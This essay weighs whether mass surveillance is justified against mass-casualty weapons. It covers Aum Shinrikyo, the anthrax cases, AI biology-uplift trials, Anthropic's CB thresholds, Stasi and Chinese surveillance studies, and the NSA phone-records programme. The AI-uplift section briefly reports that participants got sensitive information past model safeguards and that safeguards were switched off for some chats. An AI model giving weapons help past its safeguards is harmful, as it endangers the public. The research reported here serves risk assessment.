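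*The Aftermath of Aum Shinrikyo* describes two opposite lessons that people drew. One was that the cult had broken a taboo, and that later groups would copy it and solve its technical problems. The other was that a group with a billion dollars had tried for years and killed very few people. Several prominent Americans afterwards predicted a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years. No such attack came in that time, which favours the second lesson, though only for the weapons that Aum tried to make. Neither anthrax nor botulinum toxin spreads from person to person, so even a competent Aum would have caused a local disaster, not the 1.23 billion deaths in Bostrom's definition of devastation. The case is good evidence about how hard the work was in the 1990s, but we can learn little from it about contagious germs, because the cult never seriously tried to make one.

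### What the Japanese police missed

Japan could have caught Aum without watching its whole population. In 1989 members murdered a lawyer who represented the families of cult members, along with his wife and baby son, and the police took almost six years to solve the case. In 1990 the police arrested three leaders for buying land fraudulently, without knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant there. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, so an ordinary fraud case accidentally stopped the programme until 1992.

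In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling around an Aum building. The police took samples, but Bleek reports that nobody tested them until after the subway attack. In June 1994 the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. Detectives at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims.

Before 1945 the Japanese state had persecuted religious groups it considered disloyal, and VICE reports that the postwar police avoided investigating religions for fear of seeming to interfere with religious freedom. Reader (2012), a scholar of Japanese religion, notes that many people later asked why the police had not acted sooner, given signs that the movement was becoming militant. This partly supports the dilemma, because a free society's restraint did protect a group of murderers. But the police needed only targeted surveillance,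 investigating a religious group as they would any other suspect in a murder or a fraud.

The police could also act quickly once they decided to. Two days after the subway attack they raided Aum's buildings and made hundreds of arrests, and between 80 and 90 per cent of members then left, according to World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. Aum had land, factories, unhappy neighbours and defectors, and any group of that size would find it hard to hide. One person working alone leaves fewer traces but has less money, fewer skills and nobody to help. This trade-off has protected the public at least as much as the police have, and it would weaken if a machine could replace the helpers.

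*Tokyo subway attack responses 'eroded freedoms'* (2012), a summary of Reader's argument, says that after the attack the media and right-wing politicians drove an anti-cult campaign that damaged religious freedom in Japan, and that an obsession with brainwashing could encourage more extremism. VICE also quotes a critic who says the security forces kept using Aum's image to ask for bigger surveillance budgets. This fits Suleyman's prediction that frightened governments will watch people more, although Japan remained a democracy and did not come close to watching everyone.

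### The anthrax letters and Sverdlovsk

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores reached American news organisations and the offices of two senators. Five people died and seventeen others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences committee found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from.

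If the FBI was right, the attacker already had what Aum spent years failing to get, because his employer had given him the bacteria, the equipment and decades of practice. Bostrom's freedom tag would have shown him handling anthrax in a laboratory, which was his job. Only a few people have this kind of access, and their employers know who they are, so a government does not need to put the rest of the country under surveillance to vet them, count the stocks and forbid anyone to work alone. After the letters, however, the American government funded many more laboratories to study such germs, which increased the number of people with such access.

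The third case was a leak of anthrax spores from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, in April 1979. It killed at least 66 people, more than the subway attack and the letters combined. The Soviet Union had already joined the treaty that bans biological weapons. Officials blamed tainted meat for years, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible. Two years later the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

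The Soviet Union watched its citizens more closely than almost any country of its time, but this did not prevent the leak. The surveillance probably helped officials hide it, because doctors and relatives had no safe way to challenge the story about the meat. The leak was an accident, so it does not show that surveillance fails against attackers. But the dilemma presents oppression as something people must accept to be safe, and the people of Sverdlovsk lived under an oppressive government that was secretly making the weapon that killed them. Bostrom's system would have to cover the laboratories of whichever state ran it, and a government with a secret weapons programme would exempt them.

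### AI help on a screen and in a laboratory

In the Aum and Fort Detrick cases, skill and access to the right material mattered far more than the price of equipment. AI could make lack of skill less of a barrier by giving untrained people expert advice. Two studies from February 2026 tested this with models of about the same age and got very different results.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Almost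 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet but no AI, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off. Everybody worked without a teacher on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

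The main measure was whether a participant finished the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This is too uncertain to show whether AI helped, since it is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

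Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing. After the trial, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5 per cent. People with AI also got further through the procedures, reaching 21 of 22 intermediate steps more often than people without it. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without it.

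Participants with AI became somewhat less confident in it over the weeks, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because much of the skill is easier to show than to describe. The models also made mistakes that novices could not catch, such as recommending the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals.

The trial is relevant to the seminar story because participants received ready-made pieces of DNA and more than nine in ten still did not finish. A machine that prints DNA cheaply would not have helped them much. But five people with almost no experience and no AI did finish, given a fully equipped laboratory and two months. The same share of a large population would be many people, though most of them would lack the laboratory and its supplies.

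Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst case. They left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attack harder, and they simplified some of the tasks. But the models they tested are now more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer ones.

### What AI developers infer

Most of the evidence on current AI models comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to make a new one.

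In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it had not reached CB-2, though it said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic reached the same verdicts on CB-1 and CB-2 for Claude Opus 5.

These are precautionary judgements based on tests and expert opinion. Nobody has measured how many more people could make a weapon with Mythos 5 than without it. This matters because results for the same model have already differed between planning on a screen and working in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 partly because, in the company's own trials, the model gave novices notable help with acquiring bioweapons. Opus 4 was also one of the models in the laboratory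 trial, where the benefit was modest at best.

Outsiders can only partly check the CB-2 verdicts. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed, from the public evidence, that a later version of the model probably did not reach CB-2. But it found that the verdict depended heavily on a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check. The threshold has also changed. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, published by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company policies, CB-2 used to refer to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, whereas a model must now be able to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording appears harder for a model to meet.

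Safeguards also work only where they are applied. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the gap lasted eleven months and that the company disclosed it itself in its August risk report. The gap means that a judgement about the risk from a "safeguarded" model can be wrong even if the judgement about the model is right. It is not evidence that any contractor misused a model.

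In September Anthropic published five cases of biological work that it had blocked. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the users were all working scientists, and the company could not say that they intended harm. One user was preparing a grant application for research on the chikungunya virus, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* says there were signs that a military research body would receive the work. The clearest cases to date therefore involve trained people, and one may involve a state. This fits the laboratory trial, since an expert can spot mistakes by a model that a novice often misses. These cases also resemble the government laboratories at Fort Detrick and Sverdlovsk more than the professor's garage.

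Cyberattacks need no laboratory, so advice on them should be easier to act on. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 scored far above Claude Opus 4.8, and modestly above the earlier Mythos Preview, on tests such as exploit development (writing code that uses a flaw to break into a system). The company measured these scores on its own product. The inference that a small group could therefore shut down hospitals or a power grid assumes that attackers can get the model without its safeguards and that defenders with similar tools have not already fixed the flaws.

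### Which steps are still hard

Knowing what to do is no longer much of an obstacle, and that seems unlikely to change. Novices still found handling living material very difficult in mid-2025, but there is less reason to expect that difficulty to last. Better models will make fewer mistakes, and a model could use a camera to monitor a beginner's hand movements. Hong and colleagues note that their result does not cover tools that automate laboratory work.

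Getting a dangerous strain or its DNA depends more on policy than on skill. Aum avoided ordinary suppliers of bacteria, apparently because it feared the police could trace the purchase. That obstacle will last as long as suppliers keep records and check their customers, for example by screening DNA orders.

Aum also had trouble spreading the agent, but people would spread a contagious germ themselves. The difficulty of spreading an agent may therefore offer the least protection against the weapon that could kill the most people. An attacker would still have to make a germ that spreads well and kills. That is much harder than copying a harmless virus, though neither the history nor the trial shows how much harder.

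A modest improvement at several steps could matter. In a hypothetical attack with five independent steps, a novice with a 30 per cent chance at each would succeed about once in 400 attempts. If two of those chances rise to 90 per cent, the rate becomes about one in 46. But if one step stays close to impossible, success remains unlikely even if the other four become easier, so a government could stop most attacks from succeeding by keeping a single step that hard.

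Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple, cheap instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group cause a catastrophe. He says nobody knows of one today. But he thinks weapons of the kind Aum wanted are probably far easier to develop now than when Aum sought them, and he expects somebody to find such a recipe eventually. He admits that this rests more on intuition than on detailed argument. He also notes that whether a recipe is ruinous depends partly on the defences against it, such as how many people are immune to a germ.

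The evidence supports fair confidence that an untrained person could not have started a pandemic in 2025, even with a chatbot. It supports much less confidence that this will still be true in 2030, and it was never very reassuring about trained people with access to a laboratory.

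## What pervasive surveillance does to a society

The dilemma also assumes that close monitoring tends to become oppressive. The best measurements of what monitoring does to a society come from East Germany, where economists compared places with more and fewer informers, and from China, where they studied what happened after the police bought facial-recognition software. Both countries were already dictatorships when they built these systems, so the findings are weaker evidence about what the same systems would do to a democracy.

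### From watching to obedience

Most opponents of a dictatorship keep quiet, so the government first has to find them. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, relied mainly on unofficial informers, ordinary people who kept their jobs and secretly reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends. According to *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019), some of these reports led to arrests, but the Stasi preferred quieter methods. It could keep a student out of university, block a promotion or spread a distorted story with enough truth in it to ruin somebody's reputation. Relatives of dissidents regularly got into trouble too.

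Punishing a few people can keep many others from protesting, because most people will join a protest only if enough others do. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes a crowd of 100 in which one person will riot alone, another will join once one person has started, another needs two, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. But if the person who needed one companion now needs two, the riot stops at a single rioter, even though the other 99 people feel the same as before. A government that knows whom to frighten can prevent a mass movement in the same way.

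People who cannot tell who is listening also start to censor themselves. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) cites research finding that online activists in Saudi Arabia criticised the government less after it had imprisoned or tortured them. But the arrests also led more people to search for the activists' names and made their followers more hostile to the government. Less visible methods avoid some of this backlash. Chinese censors, for example, have left much criticism of the government online and concentrated on removing posts that might bring people together to act. Opponents who cannot find each other may stay isolated even when there are many of them.

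Surveillance also produces data that improves later surveillance. Karpa and his co-authors argue that an authoritarian state can pass the data it collects to domestic technology companies, which use it to train software that the state then buys. But self-censorship makes some of this data unreliable, because people who hide their opinions from their neighbours also hide them from the police. A government can therefore track everyone's movements and still badly misjudge how many people want it removed from power.

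### How AI reduces the labour

Surveillance used to need many people. In the 1980s the Stasi had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 informers, or roughly one for every 75 East Germans. At the same ratio, China would need almost 19 million. Employees and informers need pay or favours, and some may be lazy, corrupt or secretly sympathetic to the people they watch.

Software can replace part of this workforce. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) mentions a contract that a city police department in Heilongjiang province signed in 2018 for a facial-recognition system covering at least 30 million people, far more than the population of East Germany. The paper also found that Chinese police departments hired significantly fewer officers a year after buying such technology, and that a larger share of the recruits went into desk jobs. Karpa and colleagues report that censorship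 in China once occupied thousands of party and police workers, and that machine learning has since taken over some of their work.

AI's cost advantage over people is greatest when reviewing material about people who have done nothing of interest. The Stasi had to choose whom to listen to. Software that can transcribe, translate and summarise conversations greatly reduces the need to choose, though somebody still has to act on the results.

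### What the Stasi left behind

The harm informers did is difficult to measure because the Stasi did not place them at random. If it sent more of them to restless towns, those towns might have been different even without informers. Lichter and colleagues got around this by using district borders, where the density of informers often changed while the laws stayed the same. Laws came from the central government, but each Stasi district office decided for itself how to watch its territory.

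They compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of these borders. A county might still have had more informers for local reasons, so they predicted each county's informer density from the average in the rest of its district and used only the predicted part. The outcome data came mostly from a survey in which East Germans were first interviewed in June 1990 and then followed for two decades, even if they moved.

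The average county had 38 active informers per 10,000 residents. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase, or about 14 more informers per 10,000 residents.

| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect of the extra informers |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Cooperative (reciprocal) behaviour | 0.18 standard deviations lower |
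| Interest in politics | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income | 84 euros lower, or about 5 per cent |

The effect on trust is modest, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the population to about the 46th percentile. The effect on income is as large as that of 0.6 fewer years of schooling, and lower educational attainment seems to be one of its main causes. People from heavily watched counties were already less interested in politics just after reunification, but the differences in income and unemployment became clear only in the mid-1990s. Turnout was already lower in the 1990 elections, two years before citizens could ask to read their files, so the damage did not come only from learning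 afterwards who had informed on them. The effects were smaller among people born in 1974 or later, who had spent only part of their childhood under the regime.

These results depend heavily on the border comparison. In a simple comparison of all counties, people in places with more informers were slightly *more* trusting. The sign changed in the same way for three of the eight outcomes. Lichter and his co-authors think the Stasi may have put more informers in places with stronger communities and better economic prospects, which would have hidden the damage. They found no significant differences between the paired counties in turnout, unemployment or self-employment before East Germany existed. Some uncertainty remains because there are only 14 districts. The result for self-employment also narrowly fails two of the stricter statistical tests. The peer-reviewed version, published under the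 same title (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch 2021), reaches the same conclusion about trust.

The study is unusually relevant to the dilemma because people on both sides of each border lived under the same dictatorship. The estimates changed little when the economists accounted for local political arrests, so more surveillance appears to have done harm beyond that of the arrests. But some of that harm may have come from the use of informers. East Germans who feared informers had to wonder about their friends and colleagues, whereas a street camera gives nobody a reason to distrust a friend. Software that reads private messages might have effects closer to those of an informer, but nobody has measured them over decades.

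### Facial recognition and protest in China

Beraja and his co-authors asked whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial-recognition AI, and whether the purchases then reduce unrest. They took 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports and matched them with government purchasing records. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott.

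When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, the number of AI contracts its police and security agencies signed in the following quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Something else, such as a local economic slump, could have caused both increases, so the economists looked at unrest that they could attribute to the weather. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, rain or thunder can determine whether a local protest takes place, but it is unlikely to affect police software purchases directly. Unrest attributed to the weather had a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

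To test whether the technology worked, Beraja and colleagues again used the weather, measuring how much unrest followed when conditions favoured it. A direct comparison of well-equipped and poorly equipped places would be misleading, because police buy more AI where they expect trouble. Where police had signed one standard deviation more facial-recognition contracts in earlier quarters, weather that favoured unrest produced about a quarter less of it than usual. A similar increase in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras halved the weather's effect. Cameras without the AI made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies such as hospitals and schools.

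This is good evidence that the technology helps to suppress unrest, but the evidence that unrest leads to purchases is stronger. The one-quarter reduction is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level in two of the four versions of the calculation. Earlier purchases, unlike the weather, do not vary by chance, and police who buy a lot of AI may also be more capable in other ways. The comparison with hospitals and schools makes this less likely but does not rule it out. News reports may also miss some unrest, although the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently.

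The contracts also helped the companies that won them. Within two years of its first contract from a police or security agency in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. Some of these products were for commercial customers, and the companies became three times as likely to start exporting. Government spending on repression therefore helped produce better technology, some of which other governments could buy. The economists do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. A fall in unrest also does not mean that people are content. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against COVID restrictions despite the cameras, and the government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks.

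### Xinjiang and Sharp Eyes

The harshest known use of these tools is in Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where most of the country's Uyghurs live. Police there use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines information from checkpoints, cameras, phones and official records and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch analysed the system's phone app in 2019 and found that it directed officers to people who had done nothing illegal, including people who used a lot of electricity, avoided their neighbours or often left home by the back door. People who were investigated could be detained in a camp without trial.

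Sharp Eyes is a national programme, begun in 2015, that links cameras in public places, including villages. Its name comes from a Maoist slogan about the sharp eyes of the masses. In some places, residents could watch the footage at home and report what they saw.

The Chinese government justified Sharp Eyes as a way to fight crime and the Xinjiang system as a way to fight terrorism, after several deadly knife, vehicle and bomb attacks that it blamed on Uyghur militants. If a government can use such attacks to justify this much surveillance, a credible threat to kill millions would presumably help it justify more. The authorities also already distrusted a large part of Xinjiang's population, and the system gave them a way to act on that distrust. A suspicious pattern of electricity use would have mattered far less if police had needed a judge's permission to detain anyone.

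### Could a dictatorship become permanent?

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's long-term potential. This includes both extinction and a dystopia from which humanity could never recover. On this definition, a surveillance state that prevented an engineered pandemic could still be an existential catastrophe if it became locked in, so that nobody could ever remove it.

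The economist Bryan Caplan examined this possibility in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), an essay on what he called stable totalitarianism. Past totalitarian regimes ended or softened for several reasons. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died because their successors wanted something different. Freer countries also put pressure on these regimes, because people could compare their lives with life abroad and rulers feared falling behind. Caplan worried that new technology could help rulers manage succession and disloyalty, and that a world government would leave no freer country for comparison. Bostrom's remedy includes strong global governance, so it could remove this protection.

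AI makes the worry about disloyalty more concrete. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig and the security forces did not shoot. Soldiers and police officers may hold back because they have relatives in the crowd or worry about what will happen to them if the regime falls. Armed machines would have neither reason to hold back. Software could also watch generals and ministers, who have often been a greater danger to dictators than crowds have. If AI let a ruler stay in power with the help of fewer people, the ruler would have fewer people to keep happy.

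Succession is harder to automate. Rulers die, and rivals then fight for power. An AI system might go on enforcing a dead ruler's instructions, but this is speculation, and the heirs would have strong reasons to change them. Relying on a few computer systems might also make a coup easier, because the plotters would need to win over a handful of engineers instead of an army.

A dictatorship need not be unbreakable to do enormous harm, so even partial success in preventing defections and coups would matter a great deal. To use invented figures, a regime with a 2 per cent chance of falling each year has about a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. If AI reduced the annual chance to 0.2 per cent, the regime would have about an 82 per cent chance of lasting that long.

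East Germany is the obvious counterexample. It had one of the densest networks of informers in history, yet its government lost control within a few months in 1989. Although the Stasi could identify dissidents, it had no way to repair the economy or make the Soviet Union send troops. Granovetter's example also helps explain why the government lost control so quickly. People had learned to hide what they thought because they were being watched, so neither the government nor its opponents knew how many others were ready to march. Once some people had marched safely, many more joined them, and protesters eventually occupied the Stasi's offices.

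Some surveillance states have collapsed, which is a good reason not to assume that surveillance makes a regime permanent. But North Korea has lasted for almost eighty years and survived two successions, so collapse is not certain even with older methods. The regimes that did collapse also depended on people who could change sides, and AI might reduce that dependence. The history therefore gives more reason to doubt lock-in with present technology than with the technology of 2050.

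### Thiel's warning about fear

In interviews and lectures in 2024 and 2025, the investor Peter Thiel argued that fear of catastrophe could lead to a global tyranny. He said the Antichrist would rise to power by constantly warning that nuclear war, climate change, engineered germs or AI could end the world, and by promising peace and safety. Frightened people would then accept a world government with the power to stop dangerous science. Thiel considers this a more likely route to tyranny than a villain who builds the dangerous machines.

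Thiel's claim does not depend on its religious language. It resembles Suleyman's prediction that frightened states will turn to surveillance, except that Thiel has one world authority in mind and puts much of the blame on people who warn of disaster. He is right that a threat of extinction can be used to justify almost any measure, because any smaller harm looks acceptable beside it. Bostrom's argument that a country that protects privacy becomes a danger to everyone else is a good example.

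The record since 1945 gives less support to the global part of the claim. People have lived with the fear of nuclear war for eighty years, and governments responded with treaties, inspections and large arsenals rather than handing power to a world state. Fear has done more to increase surveillance within countries, where a government already has police and needs no foreign agreement. A fear can also be politically useful whether or not it is justified. If engineered pandemics are a real danger, keeping quiet about them would leave governments unprepared.

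Thiel is an odd person to give this warning, because he co-founded Palantir, whose software helps governments combine and search the data they hold. That does not make his argument wrong, but a surveillance state can also grow out of ordinary government contracts, without anyone claiming it is needed to prevent a catastrophe.

### Does surveillance create oppression?

In the two best-studied cases, oppression came before pervasive surveillance. East Germany was a one-party state before it founded the Stasi in 1950, and it greatly expanded the ministry after a popular uprising in 1953. Chinese police bought facial recognition after unrest, under a party that had ruled since 1949. Authoritarian drift in elected governments often has other causes as well. Karpa and colleagues list Hungary among the modern regimes that rule mainly by manipulating information. Viktor Orbán's party won an election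 there in 2010, then used its large majority to rewrite the constitution and weaken independent courts and media, without needing facial recognition.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares AI systems in six countries: the Xinjiang platform, number-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, and systems in the Netherlands, Israel and Russia. It found the same features that help authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although the researchers had expected these features to differ greatly between regimes. They included police use of data that other agencies had collected for administration, weak rules against misuse, and human checks that users ignored. Scattered systems could be as troubling as centralised ones, because nobody was clearly responsible for them.

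However, Sania and colleagues chose types of system already associated with authoritarian uses, and six cases cannot show how common the problem is. They also treat authoritarianism as a set of practices that can occur under any government. British police can infringe people's rights with a surveillance van without Britain becoming an autocracy. They say that AI systems "do not originate authoritarian practices" but can extend them and make them cheaper to carry out.

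The evidence therefore supports only a weaker version of the dilemma. Surveillance mainly strengthens governments that already want to control their opponents, and there is little evidence that it alone turns a government with good intentions and working courts into a tyranny. This is only partly reassuring, because a later government could inherit the equipment and abuse it, a danger Bostrom calls turnkey totalitarianism. If a country had a 1 per cent chance each year of electing leaders who would abuse the system, the chance of this happening at least once in fifty years would be about 40 per cent. The strength of the courts and the opposition at that time would matter more than the intentions of the people who installed the system.

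Suppressing dissent is also much easier than preventing a catastrophe. To discourage protest, a government needs to catch only some of its opponents, because the rest have jobs and families to lose. That threat would not deter Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, so the police would have to catch almost all of them. A surveillance system could therefore be good enough to silence an opposition movement long before it could stop a lone attacker.

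## Whether mass surveillance can find a rare attacker

Finding a lone attacker in a large population is hard for the same reason as screening healthy people for a rare disease. If hardly anyone has the disease, even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms.

### Why most alarms would be false

Two numbers describe how accurate a detection system is. Sensitivity is the share of real plotters it flags, and specificity is the share of innocent people it leaves alone. A system with a specificity of 99.9 per cent wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Police who receive an alarm need to know how likely it is that the flagged person is a plotter, which also depends on how many plotters there are.

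Bayes' rule gives that chance. In words, it is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms. If p is the share of plotters in the population, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, then

chance that an alarm is real = sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

Suppose a country of 300 million people contains 300 plotters, and its surveillance system flags 99 per cent of plotters and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 297 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If the country had three plotters instead, only about one alarm in 100,000 would be real, even though the system's error rates would be the same.

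A false alarm need not lead to an arrest. If investigators spent ten hours checking each one, the work would occupy about 1,700 of them for a year. A country that feared losing a city could hire that many, but it could not hire enough to follow every suspect around the clock. In 2009, more than 100 FBI agents from the Denver office worked on the case of one man, Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway.

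The system in the example flags about a thousand innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom thinks the public would agree to jail up to a hundred per plotter after losing several cities. The system would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01 per cent to reach that ratio, and the country would still be jailing about 30,000 innocent people.

Bostrom also mentions a policy of locking up anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. This is a similar standard, since a 1 per cent chance means 99 innocent people for each plotter. Someone flagged in the example has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a plotter, so the alarm alone would not justify detention under this policy. Bostrom suggests a milder version that would only keep people above the threshold away from the necessary equipment and materials, which would do much less harm to the innocent.

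Engineers could reduce false alarms by making the system react only to stronger evidence, but it would then miss more plotters. Police can accept missing some burglars, but missing even a few plotters is much harder to accept when their weapon could kill billions. A system that detects 99 per cent of plotters would still miss three of the 300.

### A second check

The usual remedy for false alarms is to check again. The table shows what a second check would do in the same country if it were as accurate as the first and police acted only when both raised an alarm.

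| Arrangement | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 99.9 per cent specificity | 297 | 300,000 | About 1,000 |
| One check, 99.99 per cent specificity | 297 | 30,000 | About 100 |
| Two independent checks, 99.9 per cent each | 294 | 300 | About 1 |
| Two checks, but a tenth of the first check's false alarms always fool the second | 294 | 30,300 | About 100 |

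Two independent checks flag far fewer innocent people than one, and miss only three more plotters. But the checks are independent only if a mistake by the first doesn't make the same mistake by the second more likely. If both react to someone buying fertiliser and reading about explosives, both will flag the same farmer. In the last row, 90 per cent of the first check's mistakes are still independent of the second's, yet about a hundred times as many innocent people are flagged as with full independence.

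Bostrom's idea of showing anonymous footage to a hundred random citizens has the same weakness, because they all see the same evidence. If each citizen independently had a 1 per cent chance of misjudging an innocent scene, ten or more would do so less than once in ten million cases. But a hobbyist growing bacteria in his kitchen might worry one viewer in five, and then at least ten of the hundred would object almost every time. A better second check would use different evidence, such as a visit or a conversation with the hobbyist's employer.

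### What bulk telephone records achieved

The best-documented trial of mass collection in a democracy is the National Security Agency's telephone records programme, which ran under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act from 2006. The agency collected nearly all the call records of certain American telephone companies and kept them for five years. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

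Analysts started with a number they had reason to link to terrorism, then looked at the numbers it had been in contact with, the contacts of those numbers, and the contacts of those. They did not search the whole collection for people who behaved like terrorists. If every phone had been in contact with 100 others, these three "hops" would reach about a million numbers. The programme therefore tested whether everyone's records help to find the associates of a known suspect, which should be easier than finding an attacker without a suspect to start from.

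Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, then examined it with access to classified material. In *Statement of David Medine* (2014), the Board's chairman told Congress that the programme had shown "only minimal value" against terrorism. The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation's outcome, and no plot that it had directly helped to discover or disrupt.

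The intelligence agencies had compiled a list of 54 successes for their surveillance programmes, 12 of which involved Section 215. The Board reviewed these 12 and found that in five, the records had helped to show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection. In most of the others, the records had added or confirmed details, nearly always details that the FBI had also obtained by other means. The records arguably led to an unknown suspect in only one case, that of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab and was not planning an attack.

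The Board also described how targeted surveillance had led investigators to Zazi. The NSA was already monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when Zazi wrote to him for advice on mixing explosives. The FBI identified Zazi and followed him to New York, where he realised he was being watched and abandoned the attack. The bulk telephone records later supplied a number for one of his accomplices, whom the FBI already knew about.

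Officials had argued that the programme could have helped prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. In early 2000 the NSA listened to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and one of the future hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, without knowing that he was calling from San Diego. Nationwide phone records could have revealed his location. But the CIA already knew who Mihdhar was and that he had an American visa, and it did not tell the FBI or put him on a watchlist. The Board also thought that investigators could have traced the calls without collecting the whole country's records.

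### The agencies' case

The agencies valued the programme partly for its speed and partly for its ability to rule out threats. Just Security, a website on national security law, reports two examples from testimony by James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, the government quickly established that there was no larger plot involving New York. That summer, it also established that threats against American embassies were not connected to a planned attack at home. Such answers save investigators time during an emergency. However, a review group appointed by President Obama warned that the programme held only part of the records of a few companies, so finding no connection did not prove that none existed.

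This gap also makes the poor results less conclusive, since a complete collection might have done better. Even if surveillance catches nobody, it may slow plotters by making them avoid telephones, and a count of discovered plots would not include that benefit. The Board accepted that intelligence tools are often useful together even when none of them is decisive, and its five members split three to two on the programme's value. But if a programme's benefits are this hard to observe, its supporters cannot be confident that they are large.

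In 2015 Congress replaced the programme with a narrower one, in which the companies kept the records and the NSA requested those within two hops of a suspect. The new programme did no better. In the Board's 2020 report, *Statement of Board Members Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze* says that it cost at least $100 million and produced minimal intelligence compared with other national security programmes. It also had persistent problems with the accuracy of its data. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting records, and the Board notes that it kept only the very small number it had already cited in reports.

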